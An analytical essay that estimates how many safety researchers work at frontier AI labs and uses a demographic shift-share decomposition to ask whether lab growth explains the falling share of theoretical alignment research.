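Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public material for people doing safety-related work at the three labs and xAI. It found 373, of whom 119 were at Anthropic. Olson's column of 18 March 2026 doesn't divide the other 254 among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Glass.ai estimated that the four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so the safety staff it found made up at most 3.4 per cent.

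The definition was deliberately broad, covering work on aligning models with human values, on security, and on preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Glass.ai also looked beyond job titles, because a safety researcher may be listed only as a "member of technical staff". It counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people for reporting flaws. Many of those participants never join the staff.

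A search of public profiles also misses anyone who doesn't have one or whose profile doesn't mention safety. Olson says the count probably leaves out some relevant staff. The count therefore has errors in both directions, and the total doesn't show which is larger.

All three labs told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that it embeds safety in all its key teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said its teams were extensive. xAI didn't answer.

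A company accused of neglecting safety would probably say this whether or not it was true, and nobody can check it without numbers. Still, Kolter's testimony two months later gives the objection some support. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff by Glass.ai's definition, only 54 of the 373 would be left for Google DeepMind and xAI together. Google DeepMind's AGI teams alone had 30 to 50 people in 2024, not counting Gemini Safety or anyone in security. So Glass.ai probably either found far fewer than 200 people at OpenAI or missed many at Google. Kolter may also have been using an even wider definition than Glass.ai's.

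McAleese's count of 85 for the three labs in September 2025 isn't directly comparable with Glass.ai's 373, which includes xAI. Anthropic is the only lab with a separate figure in both counts, and Glass.ai's figure of 119 is about three times McAleese's 40. Six months of hiring and researchers McAleese missed could each explain part of that difference, but McAleese and Glass.ai were also looking for different kinds of people.

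### The jobs that make up the gap

Kolter's list of teams and the description of Glass.ai's search show which jobs a wide count adds. The table sorts these jobs by the narrow definition. Its third column is a judgement about typical staff in each kind of work, so individuals may differ.

| Kind of work | Examples at the labs | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on aligning and understanding models | OpenAI's alignment team, Google DeepMind's interpretability group | Yes | Yes |
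| Testing for dangerous abilities | OpenAI's preparedness team, Google DeepMind's frontier safety work | Those who do research | Yes |
| Product safeguards | Guardrails at OpenAI, safety training for Gemini | Usually no | Yes |
| Investigating misuse | OpenAI's investigations teams | No | Yes |
| Policy for model behaviour | OpenAI's model policy team | Usually no | Yes |
| Security | Staff who protect models and company systems | No | Yes |

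Job titles and team names often don't settle who should be counted. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, had led its Safeguards Research Team. The word "safeguards" suggests protection for a product, while "research" suggests the narrow definition. Work on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an 84-page set of moral guidelines written mainly by one person, is also hard to classify. The constitution is meant to shape the model's values, which is close to the central aim of alignment, but writing it is neither an experiment nor a proof. Anyone counting staff would have to decide whether its main author is a theorist, a policy writer or both.

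A much larger boundary case arose in 2026, when Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Including all of them would raise a wide count from Glass.ai's 119 to about 270 without any new hires. A narrow count would not change, because none of that work is research on the safety of advanced AI. A stricter wide count might include the security engineers, on the grounds that a stolen model is dangerous, and exclude those who keep the service running. That would require knowing how the 150 were divided.

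Olson had good reason to use the wide definition when she asked how much the companies invest in safety, because security and product safeguards may prevent more harm in a given year than a research paper does. The definition is less useful for studying a swing from theory to experiment. An engineer who encrypts customer data could not have been an alignment theorist in any ordinary sense, so counting such people only lowers the theory share.

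### Counting publications instead

The labs withhold staff figures but publish research, so one could count their papers and blog posts instead. Lennart Finke tried this in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He gave the titles to a language model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities (making models more powerful) or something else. He counted an item as safety research if its estimated probability of being about safety rounded up to one. He then fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share of its output had changed.

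Anthropic's share clearly fell, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation for safety mostly to the period around 2023, but he called the link between publications and the amount of real interest dubious.

In the replies, one commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had apparently not searched. Finke agreed that he would need to add them in a second version. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers the safety share, and that all three labs keep most of their research on improving language models private. When Finke asked whether the labs would at least publish successful results after six months or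 so, the commenter replied that they rarely share them at all.

Better data would fix some of this, but a lab's safety team can grow while safety's share of its publications falls. Suppose a lab doubles its safety team and its safety papers rise from 10 to 20 a year, while its other papers rise from 10 to 60. Safety falls from 50 to 25 per cent of the lab's output. To measure the labs' part in the swing, we need to compare their safety researchers with alignment researchers elsewhere, and by that measure this lab has doubled its contribution. Anthropic's whole staff tripled in 2024, so its safety team could have grown even if safety's share of its publications fell.

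Finke suggested weighting each item by its number of authors, which would come closer to counting people. McAleese's 2022 figure for Google DeepMind rested on a similar method. But an author count can miss staff and include outsiders. Shah and Farquhar report that most of their group's recent work on debate between AI systems is unpublished, as is most of its work on mitigations against severe risks. The team also advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years, and those papers have authors who don't work at Google DeepMind.

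Publication rules can also change. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and Finke had heard from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that permission to publish was harder to get there. If a lab tightens its rules, its safety team will appear to shrink in a publication count even if no one has left. Author lists are good for finding people a staff count missed and help to classify their work, but they can't establish the size of the team.

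### Narrow and wide estimates

The table below gives a working range for each lab, estimated from the figures above. The narrow columns are for 2017 and September 2025, the date of McAleese's latest total for the field. The wide column is for 2026 because no earlier wide count exists. The totals add the lower ends together and the upper ends together, as McAleese did for his 2022 range.

| Lab | Narrow, 2017 | Narrow, September 2025 | Wide, first half of 2026 |
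|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 9–15 | 30–70 | 50–250 |
| OpenAI | 2–15 | 15–30 | About 200 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 40–120 | 120–270 |
| Three labs together | 11–30 | 85–220 | 370–720 |

The lower ends for 2025 are McAleese's figures. Google DeepMind's upper end is the size a team of 50 in August 2024 would reach if it grew by another 39 per cent over the following year. OpenAI's is about 30, the size its team would have returned to if the company had replaced everyone it lost in 2024. Anthropic's upper end counts all 119 people Glass.ai found as technical researchers. Some of them are not, but counting them all leaves some room for researchers the search missed.

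The wide estimate for Google DeepMind gives little more than rough bounds. Its lower end is the top of the narrow range for 2024, and its upper end counts nearly everyone Glass.ai found outside Anthropic as Google DeepMind staff. The wide estimate for Anthropic runs from Glass.ai's count to that count plus the 150 transferred engineers. Even these upper ends could be too low if the labs are right that outsiders greatly undercount their safety teams.

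The upper estimates for 2017 are unlikely to both be right. They add up to 30 researchers at the two labs that existed then, but the whole field probably had only 30 to 40, including people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A combined figure of 11 to 20 leaves more of that total for the other groups.

The counts for both dates must use the same definition, whether narrow or wide. On the narrow definition, the three labs' safety teams grew at least 2.8-fold between 2017 and 2025, from at most 30 people to at least 85. Comparing the narrow figure for 2017 with the wide one for 2026 gives at least a twelvefold increase, but much of the difference consists of security engineers, investigators and policy writers, whom the 2017 count did not cover.

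An analyst could in principle compare the wide totals consistently. OpenAI had no ChatGPT to safeguard in 2017, so its wide total then may have been close to its narrow one. Google already had large products, so the analyst would have to count the people protecting them in 2017, as well as the same kinds of staff outside the three labs at both dates. Until somebody does that, analysts can use only the narrow figures to measure the labs' part in the swing since 2017.

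## Testing whether labs hire only empirical researchers

The toy example of a composition effect and McAleese's labels for organisations both assume that the labs employ no theorists. That is nearly right today, but it was much less accurate for OpenAI and DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) in their early years, when some of their best-known safety work was theoretical.

### Theory at OpenAI and DeepMind from 2017 to 2021

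At OpenAI, Paul Christiano worked on iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. Engineers then train the model to produce the combined answer by itself. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved model, so that together they can handle harder questions each round. OpenAI tried the method on small algorithmic problems, but the case for it was mostly a conceptual argument that if the person and the copies are trustworthy, and training doesn't spoil that, the next model should be trustworthy too.

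In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed the debate method. One debater attacks a step in the other's argument, the other defends it by breaking it into smaller steps, and they continue until the judge can check what is left without reading the whole argument. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan explain in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but any amount of time, by watching two optimal debaters. Because the result concerns idealised debaters, proving it doesn't require a trained model.

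DeepMind's theorists studied incentives with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. Suppose a system chooses which news articles to show and earns a reward for clicks. If a path in the diagram runs from the articles through the reader's opinions to the clicks, the system may gain by changing those opinions. Researchers can prove such results from the diagram alone, without building the system. Shah and colleagues describe this research as long-running and say that outside collaborators took part in much of it.

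Without staff lists from those years, we can only guess the number of theorists from the names on well-known papers. At OpenAI, Christiano and Irving stand out, but both also ran experiments, and Christiano helped develop the training of models from human preferences, so together they might count as one or two full-time theorists. At DeepMind, Tom Everitt and Pedro Ortega worked on causal incentives with a few colleagues, perhaps the equivalent of one to three full-time theorists. The two teams together probably had 11 to 20 people in 2017, so these two to five theorists would have made up between 10 and 45 per cent of them.

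This is a loose estimate, and it treats 2017 to 2019 as one period because some of the work named here started after 2017. DeepMind's team may also have been smaller than assumed. The earlier projection started from the company's founding in 2010, but Google DeepMind dates its AGI safety team to 2016 in a hiring post from early 2025. A straight line from the start of 2016 gives only 5 to 7 people at the end of 2017, instead of 9 to 15, which would make the same theorists a larger share of the team. On the other hand, famous papers are a biased guide to a team's daily work, and theorists are easier to remember than the engineers who ran the experiments.

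### Theory at Google DeepMind since 2023

Work on debate continued at DeepMind, where Irving moved after leaving OpenAI. The theorists there worked on a weakness in the original result, which assumes that both debaters are optimal. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones, so that an honest opponent with limited computing power can detect an error but can't find the flawed step.

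One response was doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that lets an honest debater with limited computing power prove facts to an even more limited judge, whatever resources the dishonest debater has. Shah and colleagues said in 2024 that this was not quite enough. They wanted the honest debater's work to grow only with the length of an argument that an AI could judge, but it could still grow with the length of an argument that a human could judge.

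By July 2026 the team had published prover-estimator debate, which takes a different approach to obfuscated arguments. The opponent gives a probability for each of the prover's claims and no longer has to pick the flawed step. The prover must then say which probability is unreasonable. Shah and Farquhar explain that obfuscation works against the prover here, because a prover who has hidden the flaw too well can't do this either.

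The causal research also continued. The team proved that a generally competent agent must learn a model of its world, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behaviour without assuming much about how rational the agent is. The same researchers are doing empirical work too, developing ways to measure how far language models pursue goals.

Google DeepMind still produces work that would count as theory anywhere else, so theory's share there is not zero. But Shah and Farquhar say that most of the effort on overseeing stronger systems goes into experiments with debate, especially recently. The team's early experiments suggest one reason. In theory, debate should have been nearly as good as showing the judge all the information, or even better, but language-model judges did significantly worse with debates. When there was no information gap between debaters and judges, weak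 judge models gained nothing from watching a debate. Shah and colleagues thought the models argued quite well but judged badly, so their next step was to train better judges, which more proofs could not have done.

The July 2026 summary describes seven research areas but doesn't give the number of people in each. Theory clearly features in two of them, causal alignment and the oversight work that includes debate. If the areas were equally large, causal alignment were entirely theoretical, and just under half the oversight work were theoretical, theory would make up about 20 per cent of the team's work. A share of 5 per cent is also possible, since much of the work in both areas is experimental and both may be smaller than average. Some formal work in other areas is hard to classify, such as a measure of how much hidden reasoning a model can do, but the researchers who devised it mostly run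 experiments.

### A change of approach inside one lab

Google DeepMind's safety team says it changed direction when it moved towards work on current Gemini models. It had favoured more conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to superhuman AI, and it expected Gemini's immediate problems to take a lot of effort and be a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. Today's models may be similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research that alignment methods will carry over. Choices made now may also affect later models, and if progress is very fast, a near-future Gemini could be doing the research.

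When a lab's theorists switch to empirical work, the change is within the lab and is not a composition effect. Suppose a lab has 40 safety researchers in a field of 400, and 8 of the 40 are theorists. If 4 of them start running experiments on the lab's current models, the share of theorists falls from 20 to 10 per cent in the lab and by one percentage point in the field. Growth can't explain either fall, because the lab still has 40 people and still makes up a tenth of the field.

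A lab's theory share can also halve because of hiring. If the same lab keeps its 8 theorists and adds 40 experimentalists, its theorists go from 8 out of 40 researchers to 8 out of 80. If we treat the lab as a single group, we will count this as a change inside the lab, even though all 8 theorists are still proving theorems. We would need each researcher's work history to distinguish this from a change of direction.

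Both things seem to have happened at Google DeepMind. Shah told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that over the previous year or two the team had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", which meant more software engineering relative to machine learning research. The obstacle was now getting changes into Gemini rather than a lack of ideas. A single version has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change intended to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with the others.

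The stated change of approach doesn't show how many theorists switched. It appears in the description of one relatively new area, Deep Alignment, and "conceptual" covers more than theory as defined here. Some of the team's conceptually motivated projects consist of training and testing models. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say that an orientation towards future systems sets their team apart from those at OpenAI and Anthropic. They say conceptual arguments about future risks tend to drive more of its work, and list debate among the examples. This recruitment post gives only their impression of the other companies, but if they are right, Google DeepMind probably has the highest theory share of the three labs.

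### Evidence from job adverts

Job adverts give a rough view of hiring at all three labs. The sample here comes from searches and does not cover every advert. Full lists of duties and requirements were available for seven technical safety roles, six at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. None lists proofs or formal theory, and all seven roles involve experiments, model training or testing.

OpenAI's job postings clearly seek empirical researchers. The ideal candidate for *Researcher, Alignment* can turn a vague question about a model's behaviour into a hypothesis, build a test, run it and decide what the evidence supports. For *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, who studies whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, OpenAI looks for "strong empirical ML expertise". The *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* role combines experiments with building monitoring systems for real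 use, in research projects that typically last three to six months. The *Researcher, Misalignment Research* role involves demonstrating how models could go wrong and attacking their safeguards.

The closest thing to a request for theory is in OpenAI's listing for *Researcher, Alignment Science*, where the company wants "mathematical rigor" as well as the ability to design measurable experiments. It lists both mathematics contests and competitive programming as signs of a good problem-solver. Applicants for OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* don't need a background in safety or alignment, as long as they can train and evaluate models well.

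Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) covers research on new alignment methods, interpretability and control systems, with a preference for people who have trained large models. The team lists debate among its topics, but the duties don't include proving results about it.

Anthropic opens its descriptions of two roles, one of them *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, by saying they are for someone who wants to "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". It listed that role again in June as *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), so the table counts the two listings as one role.

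| Lab | Adverts | Dates (2026) | Experiments, training or testing | Proofs or formal theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | June–November | 6 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | August | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | January–June | 2 | Not assessed |

Other adverts also suggest a preference for empirical researchers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* is for someone with a strong background in engineering, and Google DeepMind sought two research engineers to measure the risks of its most capable models. Anthropic had this preference by April 2024, when its advert for *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* was online and included the sentence about elegant experiments. Anthropic may therefore come closest to the pure composition story, in which a new employer arrives, hires experimentalists and keeps hiring them.

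Seven adverts are too few to show that the labs never look for theorists. Even if 35 per cent of all the labs' safety adverts asked for theory, a random sample of seven would include none of those about 5 per cent of the time. This sample isn't random, and six of the seven adverts come from one company.

Adverts also describe the people a company hopes to hire, who may differ from those it already employs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, warn that one listing might produce ten hires, one, or none, and that a team with 20 vacancies might not exist yet. A lab that employs five theorists but isn't hiring more would appear from its adverts to have none.

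Labs may not recruit well-known theorists through job adverts at all. In July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal and announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. He thought a machine learning lab was the best place for that work, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. By September he had co-founded an independent institute for the mathematical theory of AI safety. Jackson writes in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman did this instead of taking the OpenAI post, while The Logic reports that he took leave from his university to work at the company. Either way, his case shows that a lab can attract a theorist without adding one to its long-term staff.

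OpenAI does advertise for theorists in other parts of the company. For the role of *Research Scientist, Mathematical Sciences*, it wants people with a current or recent academic position in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science to help build models and tools for theoretical research in those fields. People hired for this role would not count towards a lab safety team.

### Why a lab might prefer experimentalists

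In the early-2025 post, Shah said that when choosing projects for Google DeepMind's team, he favoured research that the company would eventually want to use, or that outsiders would struggle to do because it needs huge amounts of computing power, access to the inner workings of the best models, or confidential knowledge. Experiments on Gemini can meet both conditions. A proof about idealised debaters needs none of those resources, and a university can employ the person who writes it.

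Shah used to believe that the team should work on whatever seemed most important, since it could do most things better than other groups. He changed his mind because there was plenty of important work that suited a lab, and other work didn't look much more important. He became more likely to suggest an outside collaboration when a colleague wanted to do work that suited a lab less well. About ten team members were doing substantial supervision of outside researchers, and over a year they had supervised around 50 people, who produced about 25 papers.

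Shah also preferred doing obvious work well to attempting a breakthrough, although he counted the debate research as a series of such practical steps. Staff could mostly choose their own projects if they persuaded him of the value and found enough collaborators. A lone theorist in a team of experimentalists could have trouble finding collaborators, especially as the team hires more experimentalists.

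The team still looks for conceptual ability. In 2025 it wanted applicants who could reason about AI systems that didn't exist yet, and it expected to hire engineers first and a more even mix later in the year. By July 2026, Farquhar and Shah wanted every researcher to be a fairly skilled engineer, and they expected the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice.

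### Estimated theory share inside the labs

The recent figure in the table combines the narrow staff estimates for September 2025 with an assumed theory share at each lab. Google DeepMind's share comes from the rough division of its research areas. The 0 to 5 per cent share for OpenAI and Anthropic is a judgement based on their job adverts, with some allowance for theorists already on staff.

| Lab | Technical safety staff | Assumed theory share | Theorists (FTEs) |
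|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30–70 | 5–20% | 1.5–14 |
| OpenAI | 15–30 | 0–5% | 0–1.5 |
| Anthropic | 40–120 | 0–5% | 0–6 |

The combined share of theorists is lowest, at about 1 per cent, if Google DeepMind has a small team with few theorists and the other two labs have large teams with none. It is highest, at about 13 per cent, if Google DeepMind has 70 people, a fifth of them theorists, and the other two teams are at the bottom of their size ranges, with 5 per cent theorists each. Using the middle of every range gives about 6 per cent.

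The labs' theory share thus fell from between 10 and 45 per cent in the years after 2017 to between 1 and 13 per cent in 2025 and 2026. The early figure is much less certain, because it depends on a guess about a handful of people, and one more theorist would move it by 5 to 9 percentage points. The number of theorists at the labs may not have fallen. The middle of the ranges suggests that it rose from three or four to about nine, while the teams grew roughly tenfold.

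## Splitting the change into its parts

The labs employ few theorists, so fast hiring by their safety teams would lower theory's share of the whole field. The size of the drop depends on whether those teams grew faster than the rest of the field. A method from demography can measure it with very little data.

One population may have a higher death rate than another because its members are older, or because people of the same age are more likely to die there. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to calculate how much of the difference comes from each cause. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, find that her method is a special case of one that economists published in 1973 to study wage gaps, for yes-or-no outcomes and explanations that consist of categories. Alignment researchers fit that case well enough, since each can be classified by whether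 they are a theorist and whether they work at one of the three labs. Kitagawa's method also needs only the totals for each group, which helps because nobody has published complete records of individual researchers.

### The formula

Let w be the lab weight, meaning the three labs' share of all technical alignment researchers. Let a be the theory share inside the labs and b the theory share everywhere else. The theory share of the whole field, s, is then

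s = wa + (1 − w)b

and its change between two dates is

Δs = Δw(ā − b̄) + w̄Δa + (1 − w̄)Δb

where Δ means the later value minus the earlier one, and a bar means the average of the two.

The first term, the lab composition effect, is the change in the lab weight multiplied by the average gap in theory share between the labs and everyone else. If the labs have proportionally fewer theorists, a rise in their weight lowers the field's theory share. If the labs grow at the same rate as the rest of the field, the term is zero, however many people they hire. The second term is the change in theory share inside the labs multiplied by their average weight, and the third is the same calculation for everyone else.

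In the toy field described earlier, the companies hire 60 experimentalists. The lab weight rises from 0 to 0.6, while the theory share stays at 0.5 outside the companies and is zero inside them. The first term is 0.6 × (0 − 0.5), or −30 percentage points, which is the entire fall. If the rest of the field also gains 10 theorists, its theory share rises to 60 per cent. The lab effect is still −30 points, but the third term adds back about 7, so the whole field's theory share falls by only 23. The companies then account for 132 per cent of the fall, which is arithmetically correct but awkward to report.

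Medical researchers had a similar problem in *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*. At a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, a combined death rate for fetuses and infants fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality among babies of similar weight contributed −8.01, and a shift in the mix of birthweights contributed +0.45. The researchers had earlier attributed about 95 per cent of the improvement to the lower mortality, but they withdrew that figure because they had calculated it from the sizes of the two parts, ignoring their signs. When the parts of a change have opposite signs, it is better to give them in points than as percentages.

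Using averages is a convention. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* applies the same averaged formula and describes the composition part as the change we would see if only the group sizes had changed. The size of that part depends on which rates are held fixed. Using the rates from the first date leaves a remainder, and Kitagawa also offered a three-part version that reports it separately. Averaging splits the remainder equally between the other two parts. The choice of rates matters more when the rates change a lot, as they do here.

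Economists call this kind of calculation a shift-share decomposition. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease*, which uses one to compare deaths among women and men, cautions that it does not by itself identify any mechanism. Here, b could fall because theorists left, because they took up experiments, or because new organisations hired only experimentalists.

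### From 2022 to 2025

McAleese did not publish a decomposition, so the calculations below are new. They use the staff figures in his 2022 list and in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. They start with a strict count of theorists, which includes only staff at organisations that McAleese classes as agent foundations or theoretical research. He introduced those categories in 2025, and the calculations also apply them to the 2022 figures.

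| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab safety staff | 55 | 85 |
| All technical staff | 277 | 604 |
| Theorists, all outside the labs | 12 | 12 |
| Lab weight | 19.9% | 14.1% |
| Theory share outside the labs | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Theory share of the field | 4.3% | 2.0% |

Of the 12 theorists in 2022, 10 worked at MIRI and 2 at ARC. MIRI had given up technical research by 2025, when there were 4 theorists at ARC, 5 at Dovetail Research, 2 at CORAL and 1 at Orthogonal. The totals match by coincidence, and only ARC appears in both. CORAL dates from 2017, so McAleese's first list either omitted its researchers or included them under "Other". Adding 2 FTEs for CORAL would raise the 2022 theory share to 5.0 per cent.

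The lab weight fell by 5.8 points, and the theory share outside the labs averaged 3.9 per cent over the two dates. Because this count has no theorists in the labs, the lab composition effect is −0.058 × (0 − 0.039), or about +0.2 points. The change outside the labs contributes 0.830 × −0.031, or about −2.6 points. The two add up to the fall of 2.3 points.

On these figures, the labs' growth explains none of the fall. Their contribution is positive, even though hiring 30 non-theorists can't raise the theory share, because the formula compares the labs with the rest of the field. Lab staff grew by 55 per cent, while listed staff elsewhere grew by 134 per cent. If the labs had kept pace, they would have had 129 people in 2025, and the field's theory share would have been 1.9 per cent instead of 2.0.

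The labs' composition effect therefore lowered the theory share only if the labs had more than 129 safety researchers in 2025. They may well have had that many, since the narrow estimates given earlier range from 85 to 220.

### Larger estimates of the lab teams

The next table repeats the calculation with larger lab teams in 2025 and everything else unchanged. The figures 370 and 720 are the ends of the wide estimate for the first half of 2026.

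| Lab staff in 2025 | Lab weight in 2025 | Fall in theory share (points) | Lab composition effect (points) | Change outside the labs (points) | Labs' part of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 14% | 2.35 | +0.22 | −2.57 | None |
| 220 | 30% | 2.71 | −0.38 | −2.33 | 14% |
| 370 | 42% | 2.98 | −0.84 | −2.14 | 28% |
| 720 | 58% | 3.36 | −1.48 | −1.89 | 44% |

The last two rows favour the lab explanation, because they compare a narrow count of the labs' staff in 2022 with a wide one in 2025 and don't widen the count at other organisations. Even so, the labs' growth explains 28 per cent of the fall with 370 staff and 44 per cent with 720. It would explain half only if the labs had about 1,000 staff.

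The 2022 figure could also be wrong. McAleese's lower bounds were 5 people at each lab, or 15 in all. Starting from 15 makes the labs' growth look much faster. But if they had 85 people in 2025, their composition effect is still only 0.3 points of the 3.1-point fall, or about 10 per cent. If they had 370, it is 37 per cent.

The choice of averages changes the result by a similar amount. In the 370 case, the lab effect is 39 per cent of the fall with the 2022 theory shares and 17 per cent with the 2025 shares. The 28 per cent figure is midway between the two.

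### Share of growth and share of the fall

The labs' share of the field's growth differs from their contribution to the fall in the theory share, though the two are easy to confuse. If the labs had 85 staff in 2025, the field gained 327 FTEs, 30 of them (9 per cent) at the labs. If they had 370, the field gained 612, of which 315 (51 per cent) were at the labs. On the higher estimate, the labs accounted for about half the field's growth, but their own growth explained little more than a quarter of the fall in the theory share.

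The labs' share of the field's growth can differ from their share of the swing to empirical work. Suppose every organisation doubled its staff and kept the same mix of theorists and experimentalists. Labs with a fifth of the staff would account for a fifth of the growth but none of the swing, because the proportion of theorists in the field would not change.

When the number of theorists stays constant, the growth figure can sensibly be read as the labs' portion of the extra theorists needed to maintain theory's share of the field. Keeping theory at 4.3 per cent of a field of 604 would have taken 26 theorists, 14 more than there were. About 1.3 of those 14, the same 9 per cent as before, would have balanced hiring at the labs, and nearly 13 would have balanced hiring elsewhere. With 370 lab staff, the field would have needed 26 or 27 extra theorists, about half of them to balance the labs'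 hiring.

The two percentages use different baselines. The decomposition compares the three labs with hypothetical labs that grew only as fast as the rest of the field. The growth figure compares them with hypothetical labs that hired just as many people but chose theorists for 4.3 per cent of the jobs. The decomposition is the right figure for judging whether the three labs outgrew everyone else. Someone who thinks the labs should have hired theorists, whatever other employers were doing, has a reason to prefer the growth figure.

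If the labs' safety teams had stayed at 55 people, the field would have had 574 people in 2025, and its 12 theorists would have made up 2.1 per cent. The theory share would therefore have halved without any growth at the labs. This result does not depend on how many safety researchers the labs actually had in 2025.

If the figure of 370 lab staff is right, the labs' growth alone could have had much the same result. Had everyone else stayed at 222 people, the 12 theorists would have been 2.0 per cent of 592. Either source of growth would have been enough to halve the theory share, and whichever came second would have had a smaller share left to reduce. Dividing this overlap between them therefore requires a convention for assigning credit. With 85 lab staff the problem hardly arises, because the labs' growth alone would have reduced the theory share only from 4.3 to 3.9 per cent.

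### New organisations outside the labs

The change outside the labs is itself partly a composition effect. In the 2025 table, organisations founded since 2023 have 243 of the 519 FTEs outside the labs. Excluding the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which was already on the 2022 list, leaves 238, nearly half of the total.

The largest new organisation is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, followed by METR with 31 and Goodfire with 29. On a strict count, one of the 238 is a theorist, at Orthogonal. Of the other 281 people outside the labs, 11 (3.9 per cent) are theorists.

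The same formula can split the change outside the labs if the new organisations take the labs' place in it. These organisations did not exist in 2022, so the calculation uses a theory share of 0.4 per cent for them at both dates.

| Source of the change, 2022–2025 | With 85 lab staff (points) | With 370 lab staff (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' changing weight | +0.22 | −0.84 |
| Organisations founded since 2023 | −1.61 | −1.35 |
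| Everyone else outside the labs | −0.95 | −0.80 |
| Total | −2.35 | −2.98 |

New organisations have the largest effect in both columns. In the column with 370 lab staff, they account for 45 per cent of the fall and the labs account for 28 per cent. Most of the change outside the labs can therefore be explained without existing researchers changing their minds, though some of the people who joined METR or Goodfire may have worked on theory before.

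The row for everyone else is harder to interpret because McAleese's second list is longer. Of the 281 people in that row, 143 work at groups that existed by 2022 but had no row of their own in that year's table. These include 7 theorists at CORAL and Dovetail. The other 138 work at 14 groups that appear on both lists.

Comparing only organisations from the first list removes the effect of the longer list and makes the labs look more important. The labs grew by 55 per cent, from 55 to 85 people, while the 14 other surviving groups grew by 23 per cent, from 112 to 138. Another 30 people in 2022 worked at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and two smaller groups that have no active row in 2025. If those groups are included and "Other" is left out, the labs' weight rises from 28 to 38 per cent. The theory share falls from 6.1 to 1.8 per cent, and the labs' composition effect accounts for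 0.6 points of that fall, or 13 per cent.

So the labs grew faster than the organisations that already existed in 2022, but their share of the field fell because so many new organisations appeared. Adding the 238 people at those new organisations to this comparison lowers the labs' share from 28 to 18 per cent.

### Theorists whom the strict count leaves out

This analysis is fragile because it rests on a count of 12 theorists. One person is 8 per cent of that total, and McAleese's labels leave some theorists out. The table below varies the assumptions one at a time. A negative lab effect means that the labs' changing weight lowered the theory share.

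| Assumption | Fall, 85 lab staff (points) | Lab effect, 85 lab staff (points) | Fall, 370 lab staff (points) | Lab effect, 370 lab staff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 2.35 | +0.22 | 2.98 | −0.84 |
| 13 theorists under "Other" in 2022 only | 7.04 | +0.39 | 7.68 | −1.48 |
| "Other" has 80 people and 13 theorists at both dates | 5.37 | +0.57 | 6.45 | −1.41 |
| Timaeus and Simplex count as theory | 0.69 | +0.28 | 1.86 | −1.05 |
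| Labs have 5 theorists at both dates | 3.32 | −0.21 | 4.22 | +0.30 |

If the "Other" row included the 13 theorists assumed earlier, theory's share of the field in 2022 would be 9 per cent instead of 4. The fall to 2025 would then be three times as large, but much of it would be spurious, because the 2025 table has no "Other" row. Adding that row to the 2025 table with the same 80 people gives a fall of 5.4 points.

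Neither version strengthens the case for the lab explanation. With 370 lab staff, the labs' part of the fall drops from 28 per cent to 19 or 22. If the labs have no theorists and the number elsewhere is the same at both dates, that number doesn't affect the percentage, because doubling it doubles both the fall and the labs' part of it. The number of theorists matters only if it changed between the two dates, and nobody knows whether the number of independent theorists rose or fell after 2022.

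How Timaeus and Simplex are classified makes a much bigger difference. McAleese files both under interpretability, with 8 and 2 FTEs. Timaeus draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about how models learn, and Simplex on computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics. If all ten counted as theorists, the field would have 22 theorists in 2025, and the fall since 2022 would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.7. That count would be too high, because both groups also run experiments on neural networks.

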